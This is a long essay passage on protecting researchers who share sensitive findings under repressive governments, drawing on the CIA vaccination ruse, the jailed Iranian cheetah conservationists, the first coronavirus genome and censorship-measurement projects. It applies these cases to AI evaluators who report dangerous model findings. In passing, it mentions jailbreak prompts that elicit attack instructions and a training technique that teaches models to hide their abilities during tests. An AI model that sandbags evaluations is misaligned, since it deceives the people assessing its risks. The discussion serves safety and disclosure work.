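Parents who brought their children to the campaign had agreed to a vaccination, not to an intelligence operation. The ruse also harmed people uninvolved in it. According to a summary for the Cato Institute by the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, the Taliban had been trying to discredit vaccines since the early 2000s, and news of the ruse made their claims more credible. In December 2012 gunmen killed several polio workers within a few days. The ruse was probably not the only motive for such attacks, because militants also objected to American drone strikes. One commander banned polio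 vaccination in his area that year until the strikes stopped.

The effect on vaccination is easier to measure. In their full study, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, used a method called difference-in-differences. They took household survey data on children born between January 2010 and July 2012 and compared those born before the revelation with those born after it. They then compared the change in districts where Islamist parties had strong support with the change in districts where they had little. Parents in the first group of districts were more likely to believe the Taliban. In simplified form:

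*Effect = (change in high-support districts) − (change in low-support districts)*

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national vaccine shortage. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination rates fell 23 to 39 percent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th. The vaccines covered polio, measles and a group of diseases that includes diphtheria (ZME Science). Girls' rates fell further than boys' (Medical Xpress, 2021).

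These figures measure the gap between high-support and low-support districts, not a fall of a third in vaccination across Pakistan. If parents in the low-support districts also lost some trust, the total damage was larger. The method also assumes that both kinds of district would have followed the same trend without the revelation. That is somewhat doubtful, because American soldiers had raided Abbottabad two months earlier, and the raid alone might have turned some of the same parents against anything they associated with the West. The study also can't easily separate the effect of the revelation from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. But the combined effect is what matters to anyone considering a similar cover, since opponents are likely to use whatever comes out.

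The deans of several American public health schools complained to President Obama in 2013. In May 2014 the White House replied that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes or their workers in its operations, or use genetic material collected through them. The promise is welcome, but it does not cover research fellowships, conservation projects or software testing, and outsiders have no obvious way to check that the agency is keeping it.

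An AI safety institute could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If an intelligence agency secretly paid for one fellowship programme and the press found out, officials in Beijing or Tehran could cite that case to cast suspicion on all the others. An evaluator who had attended a programme with no such funding years before might then have to explain their attendance to the police.

### The cheetah researchers in Iran

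The Persian Wildlife Heritage Foundation, a conservation group in Tehran, studied the Asiatic cheetah. Probably fewer than 30 remain in the wild, all in Iran. The foundation sometimes worked with Panthera, a wild-cat charity in New York, and neither side hid this. Panthera sent experts to Iran for a project that the United Nations and Iran's own environment department funded, according to National Geographic (2019). Houman Jowkar, a member of the foundation, led the government's cheetah conservation work for many years, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society (2026).

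Panthera's founder and chairman, the investor Thomas Kaplan, also helped fund United Against Nuclear Iran, an American group that had campaigned against the nuclear deal with Tehran. The World (2019) put his support at $750,000. He had not exactly kept this secret, but few people knew of it until September 2017. That month he spoke at the group's conference in New York and compared Iran to a python devouring its neighbours. In The Intercept's *Did an American Billionaire Philanthropist Play a Role in the Imprisonment of Iranian Environmentalists?* (2019), Tanya Rosen, who then worked for Panthera, said that even its senior staff had not known.

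The foundation soon saw the danger, and on 17 October it wrote to Panthera's president, Luke Hunter, to distance itself from the charity. Panthera said two years later that Hunter had not passed the letter to its other leaders until 12 February 2018. By then Iran had arrested nine people connected with the foundation, and one of them, its managing director Kavous Seyed-Emami, had died in prison. UN experts dated his arrest to 24 January, less than three weeks before his death, in a statement carried by Scoop's *Iran* (2018). The authorities said he had killed himself, but his family doubts it.

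The intelligence branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards made the arrests and alleged that the group had used its camera traps, which photograph passing animals, to spy on missile sites. Cole Burton, a conservation scientist at the University of British Columbia, thought this unlikely because the cameras have low resolution and respond only to movement. Radio Farda, the Persian service of RFE/RL, reported that some Iranian officials had also said they found no evidence of spying. As with Nikitin and the Russian navy, one part of the government approved of the work and another treated it as a crime.

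In November 2019 a court convicted the eight survivors of collaborating with an "enemy state". Six of them received prison sentences of six to ten years, according to the first reports. One defendant, Niloufar Bayani, told the court that her interrogators had threatened to inject her with hallucinogenic drugs. Iran freed the group in stages, and the last of them left prison in April 2024 under an amnesty for more than 2,000 prisoners, which AP reported was granted for the end of Ramadan.

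On 1 July 2026 security forces again arrested Jowkar and his wife, Sepideh Kashani. They also arrested her sister Sima, who has multiple sclerosis, according to Mongabay's *Iran rearrests prominent conservationists freed just two years ago* (2026). The authorities gave no reason for arresting Sima, and by early October there were no public reports of charges or releases. The foundation had broken with Panthera almost nine years earlier and no longer existed. The new arrests may have had nothing to do with that history, but an old espionage conviction makes a person an easy target for the authorities.

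It is hard to say how much Kaplan's politics contributed to the first arrests. Websites linked to the Iranian government speculated about him. Kaveh Madani, a former deputy head of the environment department, suspected that interrogators kept asking why a funder of an anti-Iran group cared so much about cheetahs. However, Amnesty International counted 63 arrests of environmentalists in Iran in 2018, and most of those arrested presumably had no connection with Kaplan. American and Israeli officials were also increasingly using Iran's environmental problems to criticise its government. The Revolutionary Guards might well have arrested the group anyway, but Kaplan's speech made their accusation easier to believe.

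Panthera argues that Kaplan spoke as a private citizen and that it had only a narrow relationship with the foundation. It had mainly supplied camera traps, most recently 45 in early 2017, and given occasional advice. The distinction between a chairman and a private citizen is reasonable in American law, but an Iranian interrogator has no reason to respect it. Because the case was about camera traps, even a small contract to supply them was serious.

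### The case for covert partnership

Defenders of covert partnership can point out that the Iranian foundation was open with the government about its foreign assistance, and that this did not help. According to The Intercept, its staff were in constant touch with the government about the assistance. That gave the authorities a list of contacts to ask about later.

The argument is even stronger when disclosure would mean prison and the finding could save lives. Suppose the ministry has classified the evaluator's result about the power stations, and the developer plans to release the model next month. If she secretly warns a foreign institute, the stations' operators might have time to protect them. The public would not learn who found the danger, but that would harm it much less than a successful attack. A government that hides a danger from its own people also has a weak claim to know who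 gave the warning. If she understands the risk and chooses to take it, the institute seems to have little reason to refuse to listen.

This argument depends on the evaluator's choice, so it can justify hiding the partnership from the ministry but not hiding the sponsor from the evaluator. It does not justify the vaccination ruse, because the CIA concealed its purpose from the people whose agreement it needed. Internet measurement raises a similar question about consent when a study uses a stranger's computer.

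The ruse's damage to vaccination is fairly well documented. Its defenders could reply that finding bin Laden might also have saved lives, but it is uncertain whether the vaccination campaign helped to find him. People planning a secret operation are likely to overestimate what it will achieve, and outsiders who might correct them don't know about it.

The evaluator can also consent only to her own risk. If only four people could have run the test, investigators will question the other three, who never agreed to take part. The institute's open collaborators in the same country could also come under suspicion. They cannot weigh that risk, because the institute cannot tell them about it without exposing her.

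Concealment could also hurt her in court. Russian prosecutors built their case against Sutyagin around payments and meetings in foreign hotels. Both are normal in consulting, but a false name or a disguised payment would have made them look worse.

These cases cannot show how often covert partnerships fail, because successful ones usually stay secret. The choice therefore depends on judgement about the particular warning and person involved.

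On balance, the argument supports only accepting a single warning about serious harm, when the person giving it knows who she is dealing with and has no safer way to give it. It is much weaker for a long research programme, because every meeting and payment adds to the chance of discovery.

### Who answers for the harm

When a sponsor is secret, the people it harms have nobody to complain to. Sutyagin could take Russia to the European Court of Human Rights over his trial, but the court could not make a consultancy name its clients. In Pakistan, Afridi went to prison, while the families whose children missed vaccinations had no practical way to hold the CIA responsible.

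A researcher who sues a partner with government connections could have the case dismissed, even in the sponsor's own country, if the government intervenes to protect state secrets. In 2015, in a case unrelated to the cheetah researchers, an American judge dismissed a civil lawsuit against United Against Nuclear Iran after the US government intervened on those grounds. The Intercept called this highly unusual in a dispute between private parties.

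Panthera, by contrast, was a known organisation with a known chairman, so journalists could ask about the foundation's letter and a former employee could criticise the charity in public. Panthera eventually published a dated account of who had read the letter and when, and disputed Rosen's explanation of why she had resigned. The account came only after the convictions and compensated no one, but it let outsiders see that a warning had apparently stayed with one executive for almost four months.

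If a partnership has to stay hidden from the public, someone independent should at least know who the sponsor is. A lawyer or trustee in a safe country could hold that information, along with money for the researcher's legal defence and her family. The researcher should know who this person is and be able to complain to them. The arrangement adds risk, because each additional person who knows about the partnership could leak it and any record could be stolen. Accountability would also be limited, since readers would have to trust someone they had not chosen.

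### What a partner should tell the researcher

Even a partner with good reason to stay hidden from the public should tell the researcher the following before she does any work:

| Subject | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Money | Who is ultimately paying, including any government, military or intelligence funding |
| Use of the work | Who will receive her results and raw data, and whether any government will see them |
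| People | Which founders, board members and large donors campaign against her government or fund groups that do |
| Changes | Who will tell her if any of this changes, and how quickly |
| Arrest | What the partner will pay for, and whether it will speak publicly or stay silent |

The partner has to look for some of this information itself. If Rosen is right, Panthera's staff could not have warned the foundation about Kaplan because nobody had told them. An AI safety institute should therefore ask its board members and main donors about their political work before it approaches anyone at risk. A donor who pays for safety research might also pay for a campaign to restrict chip sales to China. Both may be legal, but a Chinese evaluator should hear about the campaign before her government does.

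Partners also need a way to receive warnings. The foundation told Panthera about the danger three months before the arrests, but at first its letter does not seem to have reached anyone who acted on it. When Panthera's leaders finally read it, they stopped staff travel to Iran and advised other organisations to do the same. A partner should name two people to receive such warnings and promise a reply within days.

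It is harder to decide whether to seek publicity after an arrest. Panthera said it stayed silent for almost two years because the authorities had asked it to. The Intercept identified those authorities as American. Kylie Moore-Gilbert, an academic who once shared a cell with Sepideh Kashani, took the opposite view after the arrests of July 2026, saying that "shining a spotlight is the only way" to keep the prisoners safe. Silence may help private negotiations, and publicity may deter mistreatment, but neither always works. The researcher should say in advance which she would prefer and which relative can change that decision, and her partner's government should not make the choice for her.

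Telling her who the sponsor is can also put her at risk. Russia used Sutyagin's alleged knowledge of his customers against him, so an evaluator who knows that a foreign defence ministry is paying for her work may be in more legal danger than one who does not. The partner should still tell her, even if a sponsor argues that ignorance would protect her. Ignorance did not protect the cheetah researchers, and it would take away her chance to refuse. If the sponsor's name is too dangerous for her to know, the partner should find other money or not offer her the work. Otherwise, the partner can give her the details in person, outside her country if she is free to travel, so that she does not have to keep a written copy at home.

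## Publishing through a colleague abroad: the first coronavirus genome

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had known Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney since 2011 and called him his brother, according to Australian Doctor's *Professor Eddie Holmes*. On 11 January 2020 Holmes published the genome of the new coronavirus on Zhang's behalf. The Chinese government had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission, but laboratories abroad needed the genome to build tests and start work on vaccines.

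### January 2020, day by day

The table draws mainly on Zhang's account in *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out* (TIME), Holmes's talk, published as *The discovery, origins and evolution of SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (2021), and the Associated Press investigation *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020).

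| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Samples from Wuhan reach Zhang's laboratory; an order of the same date from the National Health Commission, China's top health authority, bans unauthorised publication |
| 5 January | Zhang's team completes the genome at about 2 a.m.; he warns the health authorities and files the genome with GenBank, a public database run by the American government |
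| 8 January | Zhang meets senior health officials in Wuhan and urges emergency measures |
| 11 January | Holmes gets Zhang's consent by telephone and posts the genome on Virological, an online forum for virus researchers |
| 12 January | State laboratories publish their own genomes; officials order Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification" |
| 20 January | Chinese authorities confirm that the virus spreads between people |

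The accounts conflict on several points. The post is dated 10 January, probably because it was still the 10th in America. Australian Doctor describes Holmes looking at the genome on 5 January, but Holmes said in his talk that he received it less than an hour before he posted it. His version is more plausible because he had to ask Zhang for the file on the 11th.

Zhang and Holmes also explain the six-day delay differently. Zhang told TIME that he filed the genome with GenBank on 5 January, which the database's records confirm. GenBank can take days or weeks to look at a submission, so by Zhang's account he was waiting for its staff. Holmes told his audience that "we were told not to release the data". When a questioner said that GenBank had processed the file by 8 January, Holmes did not dispute it and talked about the pressure on Zhang instead. Both explanations may be partly true, but Zhang,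 who works in China, had more reason to play down the instructions.

Officials later said they had imposed the ban to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to get consistent results by having four state laboratories identify it at the same time. Dale Fisher, an infectious-disease specialist who visited China with the World Health Organization (WHO), told TIME that the delay seemed to him more like "appropriate verification" than malice. Verification could explain a few days' delay, but the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the virus by 2 January, and two other government laboratories had done so by 5 January. State laboratories published only after Holmes did on 11 January, and so soon after that they probably had few doubts left to resolve.

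### The genome filed in December

Another Chinese team had tried to share the genome earlier. On 28 December 2019, Lili Ren, a virologist at a state institute in Beijing, sent GenBank a nearly complete sequence. Her submission became public only in 2024, when Republicans in Congress released documents from the US health department, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* recounts.

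Mueller reports in *Before the coronavirus pandemic, overlooked clues from Chinese scientists* that GenBank checked the file for technical problems but did not consider what it meant for public health. On 31 December, GenBank asked Ren's team to resubmit the sequence with more technical details. The team did not reply, and on 16 January the system automatically deleted the file from its queue. Ren did not answer Mueller's request for comment. The health commission's ban came three days after GenBank's request and might explain why the team did not reply, but no released document is known to show this.

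GenBank never published the original submission, but the same sequence appeared on another database, GISAID, on 12 January, and Ren's team sent GenBank a corrected version in February. The delay was therefore about two weeks. Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, told Mueller that work on prototype vaccines could probably have started that much sooner. Kristian Andersen of the Scripps Research Institute pointed out that finding a new virus in one patient would not have proved that it was making him ill.

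The committee's Republican leaders treated the filing as a reason to distrust anything Beijing said about the virus. They also criticised, with good reason, how the United States monitored GenBank, the database run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A scientist at a Chinese state institute had sent the sequence there, and nobody at the database noticed its importance. In a letter reproduced by Vote Smart, the committee later asked the NIH for any other early coronavirus sequences it had received but not posted.

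Zhang's own GenBank filing was also slow to reach the public, but he had a colleague abroad who knew what was in the file and which people urgently needed to see it. An AI evaluator who sends a serious warning through a developer's general feedback form could have the same problem as Ren. She would do better to arrange in advance for a particular person to expect it.

### What Holmes could and could not do

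China announced on 9 January that the disease was a coronavirus. A prominent scientist then wrote on Twitter that anyone with a sequence should make it public, and Holmes realised that this applied to him, Powell reports in *Sydney Uni's Edward Holmes made the critical move as Covid hit*. He called Zhang, who was on a plane about to leave for Beijing. Zhang asked for a minute to think, agreed, and had his laboratory email the file to Sydney. Holmes then called Andrew Rambaut, the biologist in Edinburgh who ran Virological, and asked him to publish it immediately. Holmes told Powell that he had the genome for 52 minutes before it went online.

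Holmes's reputation probably mattered as much as his speed. After midnight, Rambaut agreed to publish a file he had not seen, because a colleague he trusted had asked him to. An unknown sender might have had to wait until morning or answer questions first. The Chinese health authorities also had no control over the forum, which the researchers who could use the genome already read.

In the post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), Holmes said that he was writing on behalf of a group led by Zhang, and Zhang's name was at the bottom. Leaving the name out would have done little to hide the source, because few laboratories had samples from Wuhan and Zhang had spent the previous week telling officials about his result.

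Holmes also could not protect the laboratory. By the time Zhang landed after a flight of about two hours, the genome was headline news and officials had gone to his laboratory to demand an explanation. Holmes could publish only what Zhang gave him. The government held the detailed patient data and took at least two more weeks to give it to the WHO, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### How far reprisal can be proved

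The South China Morning Post reported that the order to close the laboratory on 12 January gave no reason, and cited a source who said the closure had hampered research. At the end of February, Science Chronicle (2020) relayed the newspaper's report that the laboratory had asked four times to reopen and received no reply. Australian Doctor says the closure lasted two weeks. Zhang told TIME that it was not prolonged, and a colleague said the team had screened more than 30,000 viral samples between late January and April. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless some work resumed before officials formally lifted the order.

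The date of the closure is also uncertain. A later Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Toxic*, reported that China's top health official ordered the laboratory to close on 6 January, a day after Zhang's warning, and that officials barred researchers from working with him. If so, that order could not have been punishment for the post, which appeared five days later. There may have been two orders, since Australian Doctor attributes the one on 12 January to Shanghai's health commission.

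Zhang has disputed that the closure was retaliation, and he told TIME that it was normal for the authorities to check his work. But in an email that Holmes gave to the Associated Press, Zhang wrote that officials had "used their official power against me and our colleagues". His public denial is weak evidence because he still had to work under those officials, though he did not say in that sentence what they were punishing him for. Holmes told Australian Doctor that the repercussions were "ongoing" but would not give details, in case he made things harder for his friend.

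In April 2024 the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center told Zhang's team to leave its laboratory there, and he slept outside in protest. His collaboration agreement with the centre had expired, according to Think Global Health. The centre said it was renovating the laboratory, had closed it for "safety reasons" and had provided another space, Shepparton News reported. *Scientist who first published COVID sequence locked out of lab* reports Zhang's reply that the offer came only after the eviction notice and that the new space did not meet safety standards for his team's research. On 1 May he wrote that the centre had "tentatively agreed" to let the team return, the Macau Daily Times reported.

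Shepparton News described the eviction as the latest in a series of setbacks and demotions since Zhang published the genome. But neither Zhang nor the online post about his protest linked the eviction to the genome's publication, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. An expired agreement and a renovation are ordinary reasons to move a laboratory, though they could also be a pretext.

There is strong evidence that officials obstructed Zhang in January 2020. The second order came a day after the genome's release, so they probably also punished him for the release, but nobody has proved this. The evidence for a link to the 2024 dispute is even weaker.

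### Findings that outsiders can reproduce

Holmes told Australian Doctor that in his hurry he forgot to check the file before forwarding it. "It could have been DNA from a blowfly," he said. But he told Powell that he had "cleaned it up". Even if he never looked at it, other scientists would soon have noticed a serious mistake. Bedford, a researcher who was following the outbreak, reported that five more genomes appeared on GISAID the next day, and that they differed so little that they pointed to a single recent origin.

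Laboratories with patient samples could also check the genome themselves, without having to trust Zhang, Holmes or the Chinese government. Scientists in Thailand had already detected a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan, and could now compare it with a Chinese sequence. Other laboratories could use the genome to design a test and see whether it detected the virus in people who were ill.

Some AI findings have the same advantage. If an evaluator discovers a prompt that makes a public chatbot explain how to attack a water system, a colleague abroad can enter it and report what happens. Chatbots may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the evaluator should also share the model's version, the settings and how many attempts succeeded. The check is most reliable on a model that anyone can download, because a developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

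Unlike the genome, such a prompt can be used by attackers immediately, so the colleague should follow coordinated disclosure and tell the developer first. The evaluator needs legal advice before she tells the colleague about the prompt, since China's rules on software flaws may forbid her to send it to him.

If she finds instead that her employer's unreleased model can break into a power station, the colleague could post her report as quickly as Holmes posted the genome, but nobody outside the laboratory could repeat the test. Scientists in other countries could study the virus because it had spread to patients there, but the developer may have the only copy of the model. The developer could deny the result or say that it had already fixed the problem. Readers could examine a copy of the model's answers, but someone could have altered or invented them.

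She might be able to share her testing method without the result, so her colleague could run the test as soon as the developer released the model. Others could then confirm the danger, but by then attackers would also have access to the model. If the developer had let people download it, nobody could recall every copy.

Researchers elsewhere can partly reproduce findings about general methods. For example, if she discovers that a common training technique teaches models to hide their abilities during tests, they can try the technique on their own models. Finding the same effect would support her claim, but a failure to find it would be harder to interpret because their models may differ from hers.

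### Credit, consent and the decision to release

The Virological post named the Chinese institutions involved and asked anyone who wanted to publish results from the genome in a journal to contact the team. Holmes has often pointed out that other groups sequenced the virus before Zhang did. Even so, the host of his talk introduced Holmes as the first person in the world to publish the genome, and in 2021 Holmes won an Australian science prize worth about $250,000. Zhang was also recognised abroad when the journal Nature named him one of ten people who shaped science in 2020, according to KTVZ.

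Recognition may have helped Zhang in 2024. His protest, in which he slept outside his laboratory, attracted attention in China and abroad and appears to have forced the authorities to back down, as Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab* reported. An unknown evaluator could protest in the same way for much longer without result.

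Ren, by contrast, received little public recognition for her early work until American politicians used it to criticise her government. The committee also drew attention to her funding from EcoHealth Alliance, an American group already under scrutiny for its links to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A researcher who files a finding under her own name cannot control who later praises her for it or why.

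Zhang had only a minute to give his final answer, but Holmes had been urging him to release the genome for days, so he'd had time to consider the danger. The people around him may have had less choice. A member of his staff had to send a file that the government had told laboratories not to publish, and the post named a Wuhan hospital and China's disease control centre. No published account mentions anyone asking the staff member or either institution first.

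An evaluator and her colleague can settle most of this before an emergency. They should agree on what he may publish, whose names he will use, and what he should do if he cannot reach her. She should also ask permission from anyone else the publication would expose. If she wants him to publish after her arrest, she should say so in advance, because he can't safely treat her silence as consent.

Holmes did not have the genome until Zhang agreed to send it, so Zhang could have stopped the release by refusing. The person who faces reprisal should normally keep that power, even when her safety must be weighed against a danger to millions of people. If an intermediary publishes against a researcher's wishes, others may stop confiding in him, and later warnings could be lost. If he would override her in an extreme case, he should tell her before she shows him anything. He should also be free to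 refuse to publish something that would mainly help attackers.

The evaluator's government should have a chance to act before publication if she can safely tell it about the finding. Zhang warned the health authorities six days before the genome's release, which gave them time to act and gave him evidence of good faith. But he had no agreed date after which he could publish. An evaluator with an AI finding should agree on a date with her colleague abroad before she approaches the ministry, because she may not be able to discuss it safely with him afterwards.

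## Unnamed contributors and results that others can check

Zhang's name was on the coronavirus genome, but other scientists could check the sequence without relying on his name. A researcher who cannot safely identify herself might therefore contribute anonymously, as long as others can test her findings. Censorship researchers have worked this way since 2012, with volunteers recording which websites they cannot reach from their own countries.

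### How OONI measures censorship

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) grew out of the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing. Volunteers install its free app, OONI Probe, which tries to reach a list of websites and messaging services over their own connections. OONI compares the results with control tests. If a news site opens in the control test but not for a volunteer in Cairo, someone may be blocking it or her connection may have failed, so researchers look for the same failure in many tests.

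Testing from inside the country matters because a foreign connection may not pass through the same filters. However, OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship* acknowledges that coverage is uneven because it depends on what volunteers choose to test, when and where.

The app sends each result to OONI, which publishes it automatically. *Defending the public's right to know* (pavel, 2026), a post on the Tor Project's blog, reports that the collection held billions of measurements from 245 countries and territories by May 2026. By March 2026, volunteers in Myanmar had contributed about 7.2 million measurements from 97 local networks, according to Internet in Myanmar's *Myanmar Internet Censorship and Blocking Data Explorer* (2026).

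Anyone can download OONI's data and inspect its software, so critics can check its conclusions. In Kenya, a coalition that included a journalists' union and the national law society went to court over internet disruptions. OONI supported the case with an expert report on the blocking of Telegram during school exams in 2023 and 2024, according to pavel. The report was in OONI's name, so the volunteers presumably did not have to identify themselves.

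### What can identify a volunteer

OONI warns volunteers that some governments may regard network testing as espionage, and that penalties could include fines, prison and physical assault. Its standard website test may also break local law, because the sites it tests include pornography and hate speech. Another test sends deliberately malformed requests, which a network operator could mistake for hacking. OONI calls these risks speculative and says it knows of no user who has suffered consequences. That is only mildly reassuring, because a volunteer questioned by the police might never tell OONI.

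OONI's *Data Policy*, last updated in July 2026, describes what the project collects and publishes. The table combines the policy with the warnings to volunteers.

| Information | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Time, country and network | OONI publishes all three, and a volunteer who submits results cannot leave them out |
| IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) | OONI tries to remove it, but copies may remain in technical headers or the content of a tested page |
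| IP address during a speed test | Measurement Lab, which runs the test, publishes it whatever the volunteer's OONI settings |
| Traces of the app | The volunteer's internet provider, employer or government may see that she is running it, and anyone who searches her computer may find it |

The time and network of a test may be enough to identify the volunteer who ran it. A small provider could compare the published time with its own records and see which customer was contacting the tested sites. Volunteers can reduce the danger by choosing which sites to test, skipping the speed test or keeping their results private. But they should decide before they start, because OONI rarely deletes published measurements and Measurement Lab's *Privacy Policy* says that it keeps test data indefinitely.

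OONI also tells volunteers to consult a local lawyer, and it accepts no liability. A student in Tehran may not know a lawyer she can safely ask. The warnings let her make an informed choice, but she still bears nearly all the risk.

Early in the project, an OONI developer had recruited only three testers, two of them paid, and had personally made sure each understood the warnings. In a message to a Tor mailing list, *On the ethics of soliciting measurements and informed consent*, the developer saw no reason why payment would increase the danger, though some people thought it did. The Sutyagin case suggests one reason, since a prosecutor can present a foreign payment as a spy's wages.

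A similar project, ICLab, worked through universities and needed an ethics board's approval before it could begin. According to *Ethics of Censorship Measurement*, its researchers explained to each volunteer the risks and their rights as a research participant. Volunteers probably understood more as a result, but this process can also leave a record of who agreed to take part.

### Encore and the question of consent

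Recruiting volunteers is slow. *Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) described a way to do without them, using a short piece of code that the owner of any website could add to a page. When someone opened the page, the code made her browser try to load an image from another site, such as YouTube, without displaying it. The browser then sent back a record of whether the image had loaded. The visitor did not have to install anything, and nobody asked her permission.

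Images fail to load for many reasons, so Burnett and Feamster used a statistical test. They assumed that at least 70 percent of attempts would succeed if nobody was blocking the site. For *n* attempts from a country and *x* successes, they suspected blocking if

*Pr[Binomial(n, 0.7) ≤ x] ≤ 0.05*

and the site passed the same test elsewhere. In other words, they looked for a result so poor that ordinary failures would produce it no more than 5 percent of the time. With 20 attempts, for example, ten successes would be few enough to raise suspicion and 11 would not. The method confirmed known blocking of YouTube in Pakistan, Iran and China, and of Twitter and Facebook in China and Iran.

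Over about seven months, Encore collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries. The published results cover only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which many ordinary web pages contact anyway. But when the researchers began collecting data in March 2014, they used a list of more than 300 web addresses. They cut the list to a few sites on 5 May out of ethical concern. For at least six weeks before that, some visitors' browsers may have contacted more sensitive sites without the visitors' knowledge.

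The programme committee of SIGCOMM, the conference that accepted the paper, printed a statement above it. It said that researchers should not expose users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm" without informed consent, and that the committee endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. The committee would have rejected the paper if the researchers had not consulted their universities' ethics boards, which had raised no objection. But both boards had declined to review Encore formally because they did not consider it research on human subjects, so their lack of objection is weak evidence that Encore was safe.

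In *No Encore for Encore?*, Narayanan and Zevenbergen list three arguments behind the committee's objection. Encore's requests, unlike those from advertising trackers, do not even notionally reflect what a user intended. Governments could punish people without due process. And most people who live under censorship would probably refuse to take part. The last argument seems the strongest, because researchers who expect people to refuse cannot easily justify not asking them.

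Burnett and Feamster replied that asking users for consent was impractical. They would have had to explain web tracking in many languages, and fewer people would have taken part, leaving the work to activists who already put themselves in danger. They also argued that consent never makes a user safer and may increase the risk, because someone who has agreed to a test can no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. They wrote that people have reasonable cover because browsers contact so many sites without their users' knowledge.

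They were right that consent can become evidence. Under Russia's law on undesirable organisations, for example, a signed form could help prove that someone took part in a banned group's work. But a visitor who has never heard of Encore cannot explain to the police why her browser contacted a banned site, and they may not believe her if she tries. Asking for consent also lets people refuse, which matters even if it does not make those who accept any safer. Researchers could show a plain notice and keep no record of who clicked on it, although a visitor who accepted might then have to lie under questioning.

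Narayanan and Zevenbergen viewed Encore more favourably than the committee did. They found that it had significant benefits and that researchers could reduce its potential harms, but that it could have been more transparent. They also pointed out that a conference committee reviews a study only after it is over, when any harm to participants has already happened.

A foreign AI safety group could copy Encore by hiding test questions for a national chatbot inside a popular web page. If the chatbot required a login, any question about making a pathogen would appear under a visitor's own account. That visitor would find it harder than Encore's visitors to deny asking the question, because people do not expect a web page to type questions for them. The group should use its own accounts or ask volunteers who understand the danger.

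### How each detail narrows the search

An unnamed volunteer may still be easy to identify. Suppose an evaluator sends a foreign institute her finding that an unreleased model can break into a power station. The developer lets 200 people query the model, but only 20 of them can see the test logs, and only four of those worked on the project in the week of the test. An investigator with no other clues has to guess among the people who fit every detail in the report, so if it quotes the logs and gives the week of the test, he has a one in four chance of being right.

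| Detail in the report | People who fit | Chance of naming her | What readers lose if the publisher withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's name | 200 | 1 in 200 (0.5%) | They do not know which developer to question or which release to worry about |
| Extracts from the test logs | 20 | 1 in 20 (5%) | They cannot see the instructions, the number of attempts or the failures |
| The week of the test | 4 | 1 in 4 (25%) | They cannot tell which version she tested or whether the developer has since changed it |

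The contributor's safety depends on the most revealing detail published. If the institute withholds the logs but publishes the week, the investigator still has only four suspects. The institute should therefore remove the week first, which brings the number of suspects back to 20. Giving a version number instead would help readers, but if that version existed for only a few days, its number would still reveal the week.

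Withholding the logs protects her only if nothing else in the report shows that she saw them. A sentence such as "the model succeeded in seven of ten attempts" may show that she did. Quoting her exact instructions could be worse, because the developer may have a record of who typed them, which would leave her as the only suspect. The institute could paraphrase the instructions, but that would make the test harder for other evaluators to repeat.

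The calculation assumes that all the suspects look equally likely, but an investigator will start with the person who studied abroad, complained about safety or recently met a foreigner. The evaluator knows more about these things than the institute does, so she should do the counting herself and approve the final text. She should also consider what the developer has already published, since details that are harmless alone can be revealing together.

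Withholding the model's name would protect the source best, because readers could not tell which of several developers she works for. But it would remove most of the warning's value, because the power stations' operators would not know which release to prepare for. The institute could tell the operators the name privately if she agrees and they can keep it secret.

### False results from people nobody can name

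Readers also need protection from unnamed contributors who make mistakes or lie. OONI receives enough results to look for odd patterns. In *From Heuristics to Anonymous Credentials*, OONI staff examined about 34.4 million measurements from a single month in 2025, along with other samples. They found an unfamiliar program submitting about 200 results a minute labelled as coming from China, a rate they considered unrealistic for that kind of test. They could not establish who was behind it.

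Another set of strange results, from Venezuela, arose because someone had mistakenly set the wrong time zone on the devices. OONI was able to find this out because it knew which partners there to ask.

The staff also checked whether the location the app reported matched the volunteer's actual connection. The two differed in 7.4 percent of 16,139 cases, apparently mostly because people were using virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another place. The staff saw no significant sign of tampering. But a volunteer who uses a VPN for safety can look much like someone faking their location, so a strict filter could throw out results from the most careful people.

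OONI could give each copy of the app a permanent number and block the bad ones. However, even a random number would let someone follow a volunteer from home to work and perhaps identify her. OONI has instead developed an anonymous credential, a digital certificate that proves something about its holder without revealing who she is. It was putting the system into use in 2026, as *Faulty Measurement Detection and Anonymous Credentials at OONI* (2026) reported. The system works as follows:

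1. OONI's server signs a credential, which the app keeps on the volunteer's device. The server does not store a copy.
2. The credential records when the volunteer began using the app and how many results she has sent.
3. With each new result, the app proves that these figures fall within a range, such as 100 to 500 results, without giving the exact numbers.
4. The server checks the proof and helps the app to update the credential, so that *new count = old count + 1*.

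The app also calculates a pseudonym by multiplying a secret number on the device by a code for the network. This lets OONI recognise a device when it returns to the same network, but not follow it to another. If a network starts producing false results, OONI can require devices there to have a longer record. The ranges for the number of results are broad because an exact count, such as 4,317, might fit only one person.

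This slows cheating but does not prevent it. A patient attacker can send honest results for months before sending false ones, and OONI acknowledges that it has not fully solved the problem of one person creating many identities. A strict rule also excludes honest newcomers. The system suits people who send thousands of small results, but the evaluator may send one serious report in her life and has no time to build a record.

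### Vouching for an unnamed person

Someone else would have to vouch for her, or for her result. The main ways of doing so leave different gaps:

| Method | Fabrication | Conflicts of interest | Infiltration | Power over the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
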